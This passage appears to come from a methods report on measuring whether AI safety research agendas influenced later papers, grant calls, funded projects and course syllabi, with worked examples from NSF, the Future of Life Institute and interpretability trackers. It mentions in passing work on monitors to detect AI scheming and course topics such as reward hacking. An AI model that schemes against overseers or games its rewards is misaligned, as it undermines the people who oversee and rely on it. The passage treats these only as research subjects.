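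The search should cover preprints, company reports and forum posts as well as conference papers. Forum posts usually have no abstract, so the judge can read the summary or opening paragraphs instead. The evaluator should merge each post with any preprint or paper from the same project, as with duplicate citing papers.

Five candidates may be enough for one sentence in a language-processing paper, but a row such as "define an impact regularizer" could easily have dozens of genuine matches. The evaluator can choose the limit and the threshold by running the search on papers already known to be relevant. The recent work on "harmful success" is a good test because a citation search misses it.

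More candidates also mean more false matches. Suppose the judge wrongly answers "partial" for 5% of irrelevant papers. With five irrelevant candidates, the chance of at least one false match is 23%. With 20, it is 64%, so about 19 of 30 listed problems would look addressed even if nobody had worked on any of them. Broad items such as "scalable oversight" make this worse, because almost any paper in the area is partly relevant to them. Requiring three full matches from at least two teams helps, as long as a person confirms each of those matches.

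Running the citation search and the text search separately lets researchers estimate how many relevant papers both missed. Suppose the citation search finds 40 genuine matches and the text search finds 50, with 25 in common. The text search found 25 of the 40 papers in the citation search, or 62.5%. If it found the same share of all relevant papers, there are 50 / 0.625 = 80 in total. The two searches found 65 between them, so they missed about 15. This is probably an underestimate, because papers that cite the agenda are also more likely to use its wording and so appear in both searches.

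### Public records of who works on what

Researchers sometimes record which listed problem they are working on. At the end of 2022, Neel Nanda began publishing a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. He rated each problem from A (suitable for beginners) to D (ambitious and only roughly sketched). In *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* (2023), Jay Bailey shared a public spreadsheet of the problems, meant to help people browse them, find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. It has one column for finished work and another for people who have started or want to start.

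In a September 2025 copy of the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, 28 of the first 98 problems had an entry. About 20 of these linked to work, ranging from published papers to code and class projects, and the other eight only recorded that someone was interested. Of the 13 problems rated A, the easiest rating, 11 had an entry, compared with 17 of the other 85. Easy problems may have attracted more work, but beginners may also be more likely than experienced researchers to sign up on a public sheet.

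A second tracker, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divides the same list into 339 rows. Only about 12 have a sign-up, five of them by the person who built the tracker, and the most recent is from April 2024. One problem with a sign-up there is blank in the first sheet, so an evaluator should combine the two. The second tracker replaces rating ranges such as "A–B" with a single letter. Under its ratings, 11 of the 18 beginner problems in the first 98 have an entry, instead of 11 of 13, but this is still far above the rate for the others. A later review of the whole field by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) has the same title as this tracker, so someone searching by title could confuse the two.

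The sheet's entries need checking against the papers themselves. Problem 2.2 asks how language models continue common sequences, such as days of the week, and the sheet lists *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) as related work. They found components that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They also showed that these components matter for continuing numbered lists, which is problem 2.3, but the sheet has no entry for that problem. In one model the same component helped to predict acronyms, which is relevant to problem 2.4, but the sheet doesn't list the paper there either.

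This match is good evidence of uptake but weak evidence of influence, because Gould and colleagues don't cite Nanda's list and credit a different paper as their inspiration. They do thank Nanda for a helpful discussion, so a link is possible. They also build on a finding from a hackathon project that the sheet lists under the same problem, which a search limited to papers would have missed.

Whether a paper matches a listed problem depends heavily on the problem's wording, as the two addition problems show. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a very small model to add numbers and worked out its method. The sheet lists the paper under both problems. One is about five-digit addition and subtraction, but the paper covers only addition. The other is about how addition works in larger language models, so a paper on a small model trained only on addition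 is a partial match at best.

Quirke and Barez named subtraction as a natural next step in the first paper and later studied it in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024). This second paper matches the five-digit problem better than the first, but the sheet doesn't list it. The first paper doesn't cite Nanda's list, but it does cite an earlier post that Nanda co-wrote and tries to explain a pattern that the post left unexplained. Nanda may well have influenced the project, but the list may have played no part.

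Some authors name the list as their source. The forum post *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition* (2024) takes its question from problem 4.4, about how a small network stores features when some are much rarer than others. Its author had wanted to enter the field but hadn't known how. In *Experiments in Superposition*, a report on four small projects, Thaman, Rigg and colleagues also say that the list inspired them. These statements are much stronger evidence of influence than an entry in a tracker, but a search of conference papers would miss both because they appear in informal work.

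Trackers also stop being useful when people stop updating them. About a year and a half after Nanda's list came out, Apollo Research published its own project ideas. It called Nanda's list very useful for newcomers but said that many of the ideas on it no longer reflected the frontier of the field. Researchers who took up one of the problems after that had less reason to look at the sheet or add their names to it. For those later years, an evaluator should treat a blank row as missing data and search for the work directly.

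## Tracing agenda wording in calls for grant proposals

A call for proposals comes out when a funder decides what to pay for, before papers and trackers show that people have started work on a problem. The call is dated, and staff who take a problem from an agenda often keep some of its words, so an evaluator can compare the two texts line by line.

### The procedure

1. Collect the full text of every relevant call, from a few years before the agenda to the present, with posting dates, deadlines and budgets.
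2. Choose distinctive phrases from the agenda before reading the later calls.
3. Search for each phrase in texts older than the agenda, and mark the ones that were already common.
4. Search the calls for the phrases, then read the calls in full for the same ideas in other words.
5. Look for a citation of the agenda, and find out whether its authors advised the funder.
6. Read the abstracts of the funded projects, and code the proposed work separately from the opening sentences.

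The third step matters most, because the strength of a match as evidence depends on how often the phrase appears in calls whose drafters did not use the agenda. Let p be the chance that a call contains the phrase if its drafters used the agenda, and q the chance if they did not. A match multiplies the odds that they used the agenda by p/q. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 10. A fairly common phrase with p = 0.3 and q = 0.1 raises them to 3 to 10, a probability of 23%. A rare sequence of words with p = 0.1 and q = 0.001 raises them to 10 to 1, or 91%. These numbers are invented, but an evaluator can estimate q by searching calls published before the agenda.

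Several phrases from one sentence should count as a single match, since anyone who copied the sentence would have copied them all. Long lists of phrases produce accidental matches. If a list has 100 independent phrases, each with a 1% chance of appearing in an unrelated call, the chance of at least one match is 63%.

### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) is a request for proposals (RFP) that offered about $6 million for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The web page is dated 6 December 2015, but the RFP must have been published earlier because initial proposals were due on 1 March of that year. The date on the web page for the institute's open letter is also too late.

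This call can be connected to an agenda without phrase matching, because the institute referred applicants to its research priorities document for suitable questions. The call's computer science topics were the same four as the document's: verification, validity, security and control. Daniel Dewey, one of the document's three authors, helped to run the competition. Another author, Tegmark (2015), announced in *And the winners are…* that the institute had received almost 300 proposals and chosen 37 teams to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. The institute's later page for the programme gives the total as $6.5 million.

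Phrase matching is more useful for the next step, tracing wording from the call to the funded projects. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* reproduces the grantees' abstracts, several of which repeat the call's wording.

| Subject of the project | Wording in the abstract | Where it appears earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Toy models of agents that accept correction | Names the "research priorities document" | The agenda itself |
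| Legal liability for autonomous systems | "robust and beneficial"; "supersede current capabilities" | The call's title topic and funding priorities |
| Tax policy in an automated economy | "maximize the societal benefit of AI" | The call's test of whether a project is topical |
| Systems that act as a human operator would have wanted | "Meaningful human control" | The call's definition of control |
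| Inferring programs from a user's examples | "valid behavior" | The call's topic of validity |

Applicants had good reason to borrow the call's language, even if they had changed nothing about a planned project. The institute judged proposals on how "topical" and "impactful" they were, and it required a summary that explicitly argued for both, so in most of these rows the match shows only that the applicants had read the call.

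The first row is better evidence that the applicants read the agenda, since they cited it by name and described the systems it covers in terms that do not appear in the call. But they wrote that they would "continue our preliminary efforts" on two of their three main aims, so the team that cited the agenda most plainly was already doing much of the work.

The institute also asked finalists for a short statement on how the project fitted into their existing research. These statements would help an evaluator identify relabelling much more than the public abstracts do.

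### From agenda authors to government agencies

The best-documented early link between an agenda and a government call involves Stuart Russell, the first author of the 2015 priorities. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that Russell argued for including language similar to the institute's call in a National Science Foundation (NSF) letter inviting proposals on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves. NSF is the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine. Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director there, had contacted Russell partly because of the institute's open letter. The reviewers were not sure whether the institute's own call had also played a part.

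This account gives names and a reason for the contact, which is more than most calls provide. It doesn't establish how much of Russell's language NSF adopted, so an evaluator still has to compare the texts. The source also has an interest in the result. Open Philanthropy had put $1,186,000 into the competition, Dewey had since joined its staff, and people at the institute read the review before publication.

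The reviewers also thought, more tentatively, that a programme on "explainable artificial intelligence" at DARPA, the US defence research agency, might be related to interest in the institute's call, but they had no specific information about a causal connection. An evaluator should record this link as a guess. One of the institute's grantees pointed out that explanation was already an old topic in AI, citing theorem provers and earlier learning systems that explained their reasoning.

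Tracing influence through people's roles requires dates as well as names. Dario Amodei sat on the institute's review panel in 2015, a year before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out. He argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round; ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy had the impression that the ten would not have advanced without him. If one of the four projects studied a problem from the 2016 agenda, it was not a response to that agenda, although Amodei may have influenced it in another way.

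### NSF's 2023 call beside the 2021 agenda

NSF posted its call *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* on 27 February 2023 and planned to spend $20 million over two rounds, with about nine awards in each. A learning-enabled system is one that contains machine learning components. NSF ran the programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme.

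Parts of the call closely resemble "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", which Hendrycks and colleagues had published in 2021.

| Idea | 2021 agenda | 2023 call | Distinctive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why safety matters now | Systems are "rapidly increasing in size", "acquiring new capabilities" and "deployed in high-stakes settings" | Systems "rapidly increase in size", "acquire new capabilities" and "are deployed in high-stakes settings" | Yes, as a sequence |
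| Limits of testing | Developers test "pointwise", which does little to assess "coverage" | Developers evaluate "pointwise", and "static coverage provides only limited assurance" | Yes, in combination |
| Rare events | "extreme, unusual, or adversarial events"; "tail risks" | "extreme events"; "tail-risks" | Partly |
| Surprises | "unknown unknowns" | "unknown unknowns" | No |
| Skilful pursuit of the wrong aim | "competent errors" | "competently achieving unintended objectives" | Partly |
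| False confidence | Models are "often overconfident", and unfamiliar data are the harder test | "unjustified confidence levels out-of-distribution" | No |
| Looking inside models | "discover unexpected model functionality" | "interpreting the internal logic of learned models to identify unexpected behavior" | Similar idea, different words |

The first row is the strongest evidence because the paper's abstract and NSF's call open with the same three claims, in the same order and nearly the same words. Together with the second row, this makes it very likely that someone who drafted the call had the paper or a related text available.

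The common phrases add little evidence about where the call's wording came from. In 2015, a Future of Life Institute grantee had already proposed algorithms that would act safely in the presence of "unknown unknowns". Another grantee wrote that learning systems often fail silently, which resembles the "silent failures" in NSF's call. The term "learning-enabled" in the programme's title points to a different tradition. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), posted the month before the call, used the term for systems that engineers need to certify.

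NSF didn't cite the agenda in the call's synopsis or programme description. According to a forum post, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, the call came "after a year of negotiation" and Open Philanthropy's support was essential. The post doesn't explain who negotiated or who wrote the call's text. An evaluator could ask the four NSF programme officers listed in the call.

The two documents also differ in what they cover. NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which is half of the agenda's robustness heading and much of its work on hidden backdoors. The agenda's fourth heading, systemic safety, has no clear counterpart in the call. NSF also required every project to specify safety for a whole system and to test whether its methods delivered it, which is closer to engineering practice than to the agenda. An evaluator should match the call to individual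 codebook rows, because a single similarity score would hide that NSF adopted some topics and explicitly excluded others.

### What NSF funded

On 31 October 2023, NSF (2023) announced first-round awards worth $10.9 million. Its list has 11 projects, which fall roughly into four groups.

| What the project studies | Lead institutions | Nearest topic in the 2021 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, new or changing conditions | Virginia Tech and Berkeley; Illinois and South Carolina; Pennsylvania and Berkeley; Virginia | Robustness to unusual events |
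| Watching a system while it runs | Wisconsin–Madison; Princeton | Anomaly detection |
| Safety guarantees and verification | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania; Nebraska–Lincoln and Augusta | Only a loose match |
| Generative AI, such as chatbots | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois | Alignment, in part |

The University of Virginia's project is one of the closest matches. Its researchers planned to stress-test self-driving software in rare but realistic scenarios and then fix the failures. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested stress tests with simulated rare events, but they acknowledged that industry had already done something similar. The project is good evidence that the idea was taken up, but it would be hard to attribute that to the agenda.

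NSF included interpretability in the call, and the forum post highlighted it as one of the safety topics in scope. However, none of the 11 summaries NSF published mentions reverse-engineering or interpreting a model's internal logic. The summaries are only one to three sentences long, so the full abstracts may mention some such work, but a phrase can appear in a call without leading to any award that clearly takes it up.

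The grantees' backgrounds may explain this. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most investigators in the programme came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems, which combine computing with physical machinery. The workshop organisers invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing to bring in other perspectives. Researchers in many of the grantees' fields had worked on safety guarantees long before 2021, so the wording can't show whether the money changed their research.

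The workshop report also shows that wording can be reused without a citation to its source. Its introduction repeats NSF's point about robustness to the unexpected and monitoring for unsafe behaviour, but its 16 references don't include the 2021 agenda. Two of the references are other papers with an author from the agenda's team, so searching the list for authors' names instead of the agenda's title would have produced two false matches.

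NSF set a second deadline of 16 January 2024. The workshop report confirms that this round took place but gives no total for it. NSF's archived *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme page links to awards made under the programme. The evaluator can also search award titles for "SLES", because NSF told applicants to begin their titles with that acronym. The search should cover the whole title, since joint projects may put "Collaborative Research" first. NSF may also give each university in a joint project its own award number, so the evaluator should count projects rather than award numbers.

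Two second-round projects, both running from October 2024 to September 2027, show why the abstracts need careful reading. One is described in *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, a record on CPS-VO, a website for cyber-physical systems researchers. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* reports that Kyriakos Vamvoudakis received $400,000 for the project. The abstract repeats a 31-word sentence about pointwise testing from NSF's call, with one word changed. It then describes methods from control theory, multi-agent autonomy and formal methods, and Vamvoudakis's specialisms include control theory and safe autonomy.

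The abstract for the other project, at Purdue University, appears in CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*. It doesn't use those sentences, but it concerns self-driving vehicles in complex traffic, including situations nobody has seen before, which is one of the agenda's main examples of a rare-event problem. A phrase search would link the Georgia Tech project to the 2021 agenda and miss the Purdue one, even though the Purdue project's subject is at least as close to the agenda.

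### Calls and awards in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call is also an agenda, so an evaluator can look for its wording in both earlier agendas and funded abstracts. Two of those earlier agendas have a personal link to the funder, whose 2017 review named Amodei as one of its scientific advisers and Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of both the 2016 and 2021 agendas, as a technical adviser on AI safety. This shows that the funder had contact with both men eight years before the call, but not that either of them shaped its text.

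Linking awards to this call is also difficult. In December 2025, the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announced $412,500 over two years for work on safer AI agents. The date and subject fit the call, but the funder, which had been renamed by then, also makes grants outside open competitions, so the evaluator needs the grant record before counting this award toward the call.

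Some of Open Philanthropy's money reaches researchers without a public call. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give out. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it could consider only researchers whom experts had nominated, though it planned public calls later. For the nominated grants, the choice of nominators may matter more than any published wording.

The largest recent government programme is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The institute later announced the first 60 grants and raised the total to £27 million. It described its goal as AI that follows human intent, avoids "harmful side effects" and stays under human control, without naming a research agenda. The phrase resembles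 "negative side effects" in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), but a match on such common words is almost no evidence of influence without a citation or a named adviser.

Companies have funded calls too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients, following calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. One grantee, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own aims. This work fits the monitoring heading of the 2021 agenda, but so would almost any tool for catching misbehaviour, so the shared subject alone doesn't show that the agenda influenced the fund.

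The US agencies NSF and DARPA announced a joint programme called AI Forge on 1 June 2026. The details come from a commercial blog, Granted AI (2026), so an evaluator should check them against the agencies' own documents. The blog describes planned awards of $750,000 to $3 million for university projects of up to a year, on AI problems that matter to national security. Before the launch, the agencies asked universities which groups could do the work. If the agencies publish the replies, an evaluator could search them for agenda authors and compare the replies with later calls.

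### What shared wording can establish

When a citation or adviser is on record, the evaluator can be fairly confident that the agenda or one of its authors reached the people who wrote the call. But the call might have covered the same topics anyway. For example, the Future of Life Institute's priorities document and its call came from the same conference and circle of people. If nobody had written the document, the institute might still have asked for work on verification and control, in slightly different words.

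Russell's case is somewhat stronger evidence of influence, because the open letter that accompanied the agenda helped prompt NSF to contact him. But an expert of his standing could have given similar advice without writing an agenda. The evaluator should credit Russell with a documented contribution, and the agenda only with the part that depended on it, which here is NSF's decision to contact him.

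When no adviser or citation is on record, any argument for influence rests on the wording alone. A long and unusual match, like the opening of NSF's 2023 call, can show that one text derives from the other or that both share a source. But drafters may have settled on a programme first and then borrowed a convenient paragraph to introduce it. Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety research since 2015 and might well have backed a similar programme without the 2021 paper. Dated drafts, or interviews about when the officials chose the topics and when they first saw the paper, could show whether it influenced the programme or only the wording of the call.

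Shared phrases alone can't support a claim of influence, and a lack of them doesn't rule it out, since agencies rewrite outside ideas in their own vocabulary. The interpretability passage in NSF's call has few words in common with the agenda, and a search for exact phrases would have missed it. For each call, the evaluator should therefore record the match in wording, the match in topics and any evidence of a route from the agenda to the call in separate columns, and treat the call as a sign of influence only when the last column is filled.

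## Whether grants changed what researchers worked on

A funded project can match an agenda's topic and wording and still be relabelled work that the researcher would have done without the grant. To detect this, an evaluator has to know what grantees published before the award and what similar researchers did without a grant.

### Telling redirected work from relabelling

Comparing papers is better than comparing proposals, because plans change once the work begins. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* urges evaluators to take more account of such changes. The evaluator can collect each grantee's papers from the five years before and after the award, then have coders match them to the codebook without seeing the dates.

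A change in wording alone doesn't show that a grant changed what a researcher worked on. *Science under Threat* (2026) reports that after a ban on certain words in US federal grant documents, economists with more exposure to federal funding used the flagged environmental terms less. They seem to have kept working on environmental topics, though some of the estimates are imprecise.

A change in grantees' topics isn't enough either, since the whole field may have moved. Suppose the share of grantees' papers on a listed problem rises from 10% to 30%. Over the same years it rises from 10% to 22% among rejected applicants, and from 10% to 14% among similar researchers who never applied. The estimated effect of winning is then

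(30 − 10) − (22 − 10) = 8 percentage points

Rejected applicants also moved 8 points more than non-applicants. The call may have caused this by giving them ideas, or they may have applied because they were already moving that way.

The evaluator should also check whether grantees keep working on the topic after the grant ends. If they drop it, the grant paid for some papers but didn't change what they worked on for long. Papers often appear a year or two after the work, so this check should start later than the grant's end date.

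The share of a group's papers that address a listed problem can hide some of a grant's influence. A group that publishes ten papers a year, five of them on the problem, might use a grant to hire people and publish twenty, ten of them on the problem. The share stays at half, but the group publishes five more papers on the problem each year. The evaluator therefore needs the number of papers as well as the share.

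### Who answers a targeted call

In 2011 the US National Cancer Institute published 24 "provocative questions" about cancer, many of them suggested by researchers, and invited grant applications on them. This was much like publishing a research agenda and offering funding for it. The institute's *Analysis of the Focus Shift and Relevance of Grant Applications* (2012) used text similarity to compare the 754 applications with the questions and with the applicants' earlier proposals. It classed 81.4% of the applications as relevant to the question, but only 5.2% as a departure from the applicant's earlier proposals.

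The 5.2% probably understates how many applicants changed direction. An application counted as a departure only if the similarity score of the applicant's own closest earlier proposal was less than about half that of the closest match among some 38,000 earlier proposals by anyone. So if the closest match was the applicant's own proposal, the application could not count as a departure, however different the two were. At least 52 applications from people with no earlier proposals on record also counted as no departure.

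Specialists also read 40 applications that the software had scored as nearly identical to earlier ones. In 30% of them, the applicant had reused background text but planned a significantly different experiment. An evaluator who relied on the score would have mistaken these applications for relabelling.

Applicants had some reason to stay close to their old work, because many of the applications with the best review scores were relevant to the question and resembled the applicant's earlier proposals.

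Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, found that applicants' research moved towards the topic of a call more than non-applicants' did, but that winners moved no more than rejected applicants. Their 2023 draft, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, covers 21 calls from one Swedish foundation, with 1,234 applications and 152 awards. In that draft, they scored how similar the titles and abstracts of researchers' publications were to each call, over the five years before and after it.

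Compared with matched non-applicants, applicants overall shifted their work slightly towards the call's topic, by 0.123 standard deviations. Rejected applicants shifted by 0.116. The estimated difference between winners and rejected applicants was −0.016, which was not statistically significant. Winners also did not publish significantly more papers than rejected applicants, which makes it less likely that they wrote extra papers on the topic while their other work pulled the average down.

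Mancuso and Broström think that writing an application gives people ideas and contacts that they keep using after a rejection. If so, comparing winners with losers would put the effect of the call at about zero, even though the call had changed what both groups worked on. But some applicants may already have had unpublished work on the topic, which matching on earlier papers can't rule out. In the published version, Mancuso and Broström acknowledge they have not fully separated the effect of the call from the selection of applicants. An agenda study should compare winners with rejected applicants to estimate the effect of the money, and applicants with non-applicants to estimate the effect of the call as a whole.

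### The price of a change of direction

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much funding it takes to make scientists change topic. He used targeted calls from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and measured how similar each call was to a scientist's previous papers. The algorithm, which the National Library of Medicine also uses to find related articles, scores two documents a and b as

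Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), with w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1 / f(j))

The sum runs over all topics j. Here f(j) is how common topic j is across all documents, and λ(j, x) depends on how often it occurs in document x. Two documents therefore score highly when the same rare topics occur often in both.

The online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* reports checks on about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to a given call. In the checks that standardised both measures, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised this chance three to nine times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in the money on offer. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

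Myers estimated that the average scientist would accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their earlier work in return for a fourfold increase in expected grant funding. Myers's illustration shows how modest a change that is. A researcher who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys could next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a project about one standard deviation further away would be a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

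The targeted grants may still have been worth the extra cost, because they attracted more productive scientists. But Mancuso and Broström report that although winners in Myers's data at first shifted their work towards the call's topic more than rejected applicants did, this difference faded within about five years. They found no such difference at any stage in their own study, perhaps because it covered other fields and measured similarity differently.

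People who answer a call usually work close to its topic already, so an evaluator of AI safety grants should expect many grantees to have relevant earlier papers. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in what they fund, much as agenda authors look for neglected problems. Scientists may have had good reasons to avoid those topics, which would make it more expensive to draw them in.

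The fourfold figure is not a sound basis for estimates about AI safety. A piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas a machine learning researcher can often start on a new problem with the same computers and much of the same code. Researchers who switch topics still have to learn a new literature and give up an established reputation, but nobody has shown that these barriers are as large in machine learning as in biomedicine. Safety grants also go to students and newcomers, who may have no earlier papers to compare with the grant call.

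Changing direction can also make research worse. Undark (2025) reports on a study of about 30 million papers and patents in which scientists who moved into unfamiliar areas fared worse. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that such moves lead to less influential biomedical research, and supports an earlier argument for funding people who already work on the desired topic. A safety funder who follows this advice will redirect few researchers, but can still have influence by funding work that would not otherwise have happened.

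### The 2015 AI safety grants

Open Philanthropy's April 2017 review of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition is an unusually frank attempt to judge what safety grants changed. The institute reported that the programme had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and that grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops, but these figures measure output rather than influence.

The reviewers therefore considered what would have happened to the 37 projects without the competition. They sorted most of them into groups.

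| Projects | Number | Would they have happened without the competition? |
|---|---|---|
| Especially likely to help the field grow | 4 | No explicit judgement |
| Promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself | 9 | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| Run by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources | 8 | Somewhat likely, in a similar form |
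| The Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | No explicit judgement |

If the groups don't overlap, eight projects are missing from the table. Taken at face value, the judgements mean that between 9 and 28 projects depended on the competition. The lower figure counts only projects that were unlikely to have happened otherwise, and the higher one counts all but the eight from effective altruism and one policy project. This range is too wide to tell whether the programme mostly created new work.

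The reviewers also asked what Open Philanthropy's contribution had changed. About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding bar when Open Philanthropy decided to recommend its grant. Without that grant, some might still have received money if the institute had cut other grants to make room. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. These eight projects help to estimate the effect of Open Philanthropy's money, whereas the nine in the table concern the effect of the whole competition, so the two figures should not be added.

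Even when a project depended on a grant, the money may have funded the next stage of an old plan rather than changed the researchers' direction. The reviewers had become somewhat more worried about proposals that addressed safety only in name and continued work the researchers would have done anyway, but they did not estimate how many projects were like this. Many of the grants averaged only about $60,000 a year, less than the reviewers expected one graduate student to cost. If changing topic is anywhere near as expensive in AI as in medicine, grants of that size would rarely have been enough to redirect an established group.

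Besides Open Philanthropy's stake in the programme as a funder, the review has other weaknesses as evidence. The reviewers had low confidence in several of their judgements because they had not examined the projects in depth. They also wrote the review only a year and a half into projects that often lasted three years, so they could not tell whether researchers would keep working on the topics after the funding ended.

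By December 2026, enough time had passed to check whether the grants had changed what researchers worked on. An evaluator could classify the grantees' papers from 2010 to 2025 by topic and compare them with papers by rejected applicants, if the institute shared the applicants' names. Rejected applicants who reached the final round would make the best comparison. For example, of the ten proposals that Dario Amodei had helped into that round, the panel funded four and rejected at least four. Eight proposals are too few for a statistical test, but reading both groups' later papers could still show whether the rejected applicants dropped the problems they had proposed to study.

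### Which funders safety papers credit

Acknowledgements are a quicker way to find funded work, but they give less evidence of why it was done. The conference study that used a language model to classify papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS also searched about 2,300 safety papers for the names of known safety organisations and funders. Of these, 120 papers, or about 5%, credited Open Philanthropy. The next most common philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8.

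In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to an organisation or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the researchers could retrieve had one. The number of connected papers rose thirtyfold, but their share fell from 56% to 16% because most of the growth came from papers with no recorded connection. These figures include papers by employees of companies such as Google DeepMind, so they do not measure grant funding alone.

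The true number of supported papers is probably higher. The researchers searched only the opening page and the first part of the acknowledgements, and they estimated that they had missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%, but the count would still miss papers whose funders were not on the list or whose authors forgot to mention a grant. It could also miss money that passed through another organisation. For instance, researchers who received Open Philanthropy's money through FAR.AI might thank only FAR.AI.

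An acknowledgement shows that authors connected a grant with a paper, but not that the grant changed their topic. They may have chosen it years earlier, and the funder may have picked them for that reason. A grant program can also influence papers that don't acknowledge it, because a rejected applicant can pursue the proposed project with other money.

The 120 papers are more useful as a starting point for comparing authors' work with what they did earlier. An evaluator can find the first paper in which each author credits Open Philanthropy, check when the grant started, and classify what the author published before then. Authors who were already working on the same listed problem were probably not redirected, though the grant may have helped them do more. The evaluator can ask authors who were new to the problem when they chose it and whether they had applied for the grant by then.

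## Course syllabi and reading lists

A course could influence what newcomers go on to study because it can reach them before they have settled on a problem, whereas most grants go to people who already work in a field. A syllabus shows which problems a teacher thought worth a week of class time, but not what the students read or worked on afterwards.

### How to code a syllabus

1. Decide which courses count. One workable rule is to include any course that met as a group within the chosen dates and spent at least half its sessions on AI safety. Self-study lists go in a separate file.
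2. Save a dated copy of every version, because organisers overwrite old ones.
3. Code each reading as required, optional or "choose from".
4. Record whether the agenda itself is a reading. Separately, record which codebook rows appear as weekly topics, under any of their names.
5. Note any sign that one course took its list from another.
6. Find out how many students enrolled and, if possible, how many stayed to the end.

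Required and optional readings need separate codes because few people do the optional ones. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs free online courses on AI safety, reviewed the March 2024 run of its alignment course in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) and found that the optional resources rarely had more than 20 readers each. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, since participants may not have ticked off everything they read.

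The "choose from" code is for courses like Princeton's seminar *COS 598A* (Henderson, 2025), which suggests 18 papers for its week on alignment. Two panels of students each debate one or two papers. If each panel picked one paper from the list at random, a given paper would have a one-in-nine chance of being debated. Coding all 18 as required would make the course look far more thorough than it was.

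Coders should also check titles instead of relying on names and keywords. The "Hendrycks et al. (2021)" on Henderson's list is a paper on teaching models human values, not "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". In the syllabus for Harvard's *CS 2881R*, Barak (2025) lists a paper with "distributional shift" in its title under the week on reward hacking. That paper is about systems that have an incentive to change the data they receive, which is a different problem from coping with unfamiliar conditions.

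### Seven curricula

The table applies this coding to seven curricula. The oldest is the November 2021 version of AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), which Richard Ngo designed for a programme based in Cambridge, England. That programme later became BlueDot, whose current six-unit course is set out in BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI* and *Technical AI Safety*. The MIT entry is a student reading group, described in MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). The other four are university courses from 2025: Barak's, Henderson's, an introductory course at Stanford, and Wang's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* at UC San Diego.

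"Own" means the problem is a main subject of a week, unit or lecture, even under another name. "Part" means the course covers the problem, or a closely related one, within a wider topic.

| Problem | 2021 curriculum | BlueDot now | MIT | Harvard | Stanford | UC San Diego | Princeton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects (2016) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reward hacking (2016) | Part | – | Part | Own | Part | – | Part |
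| Scalable oversight (2016) | Own | Part | Own | – | Own | – | Own |
| Safe exploration (2016) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Distributional shift (2016) | Part | – | Part | – | – | – | Part |
| Robustness to attackers (2021) | – | Part | – | Own | Own | Own | Own |
| Interpretability (2025) | Part | Own | Own | Own | Own | – | Own |

Seven courses are too few to estimate how common a topic is, and some of the codes are debatable. For example, the "Part" entries for distributional shift are based largely on goal misgeneralisation, where a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

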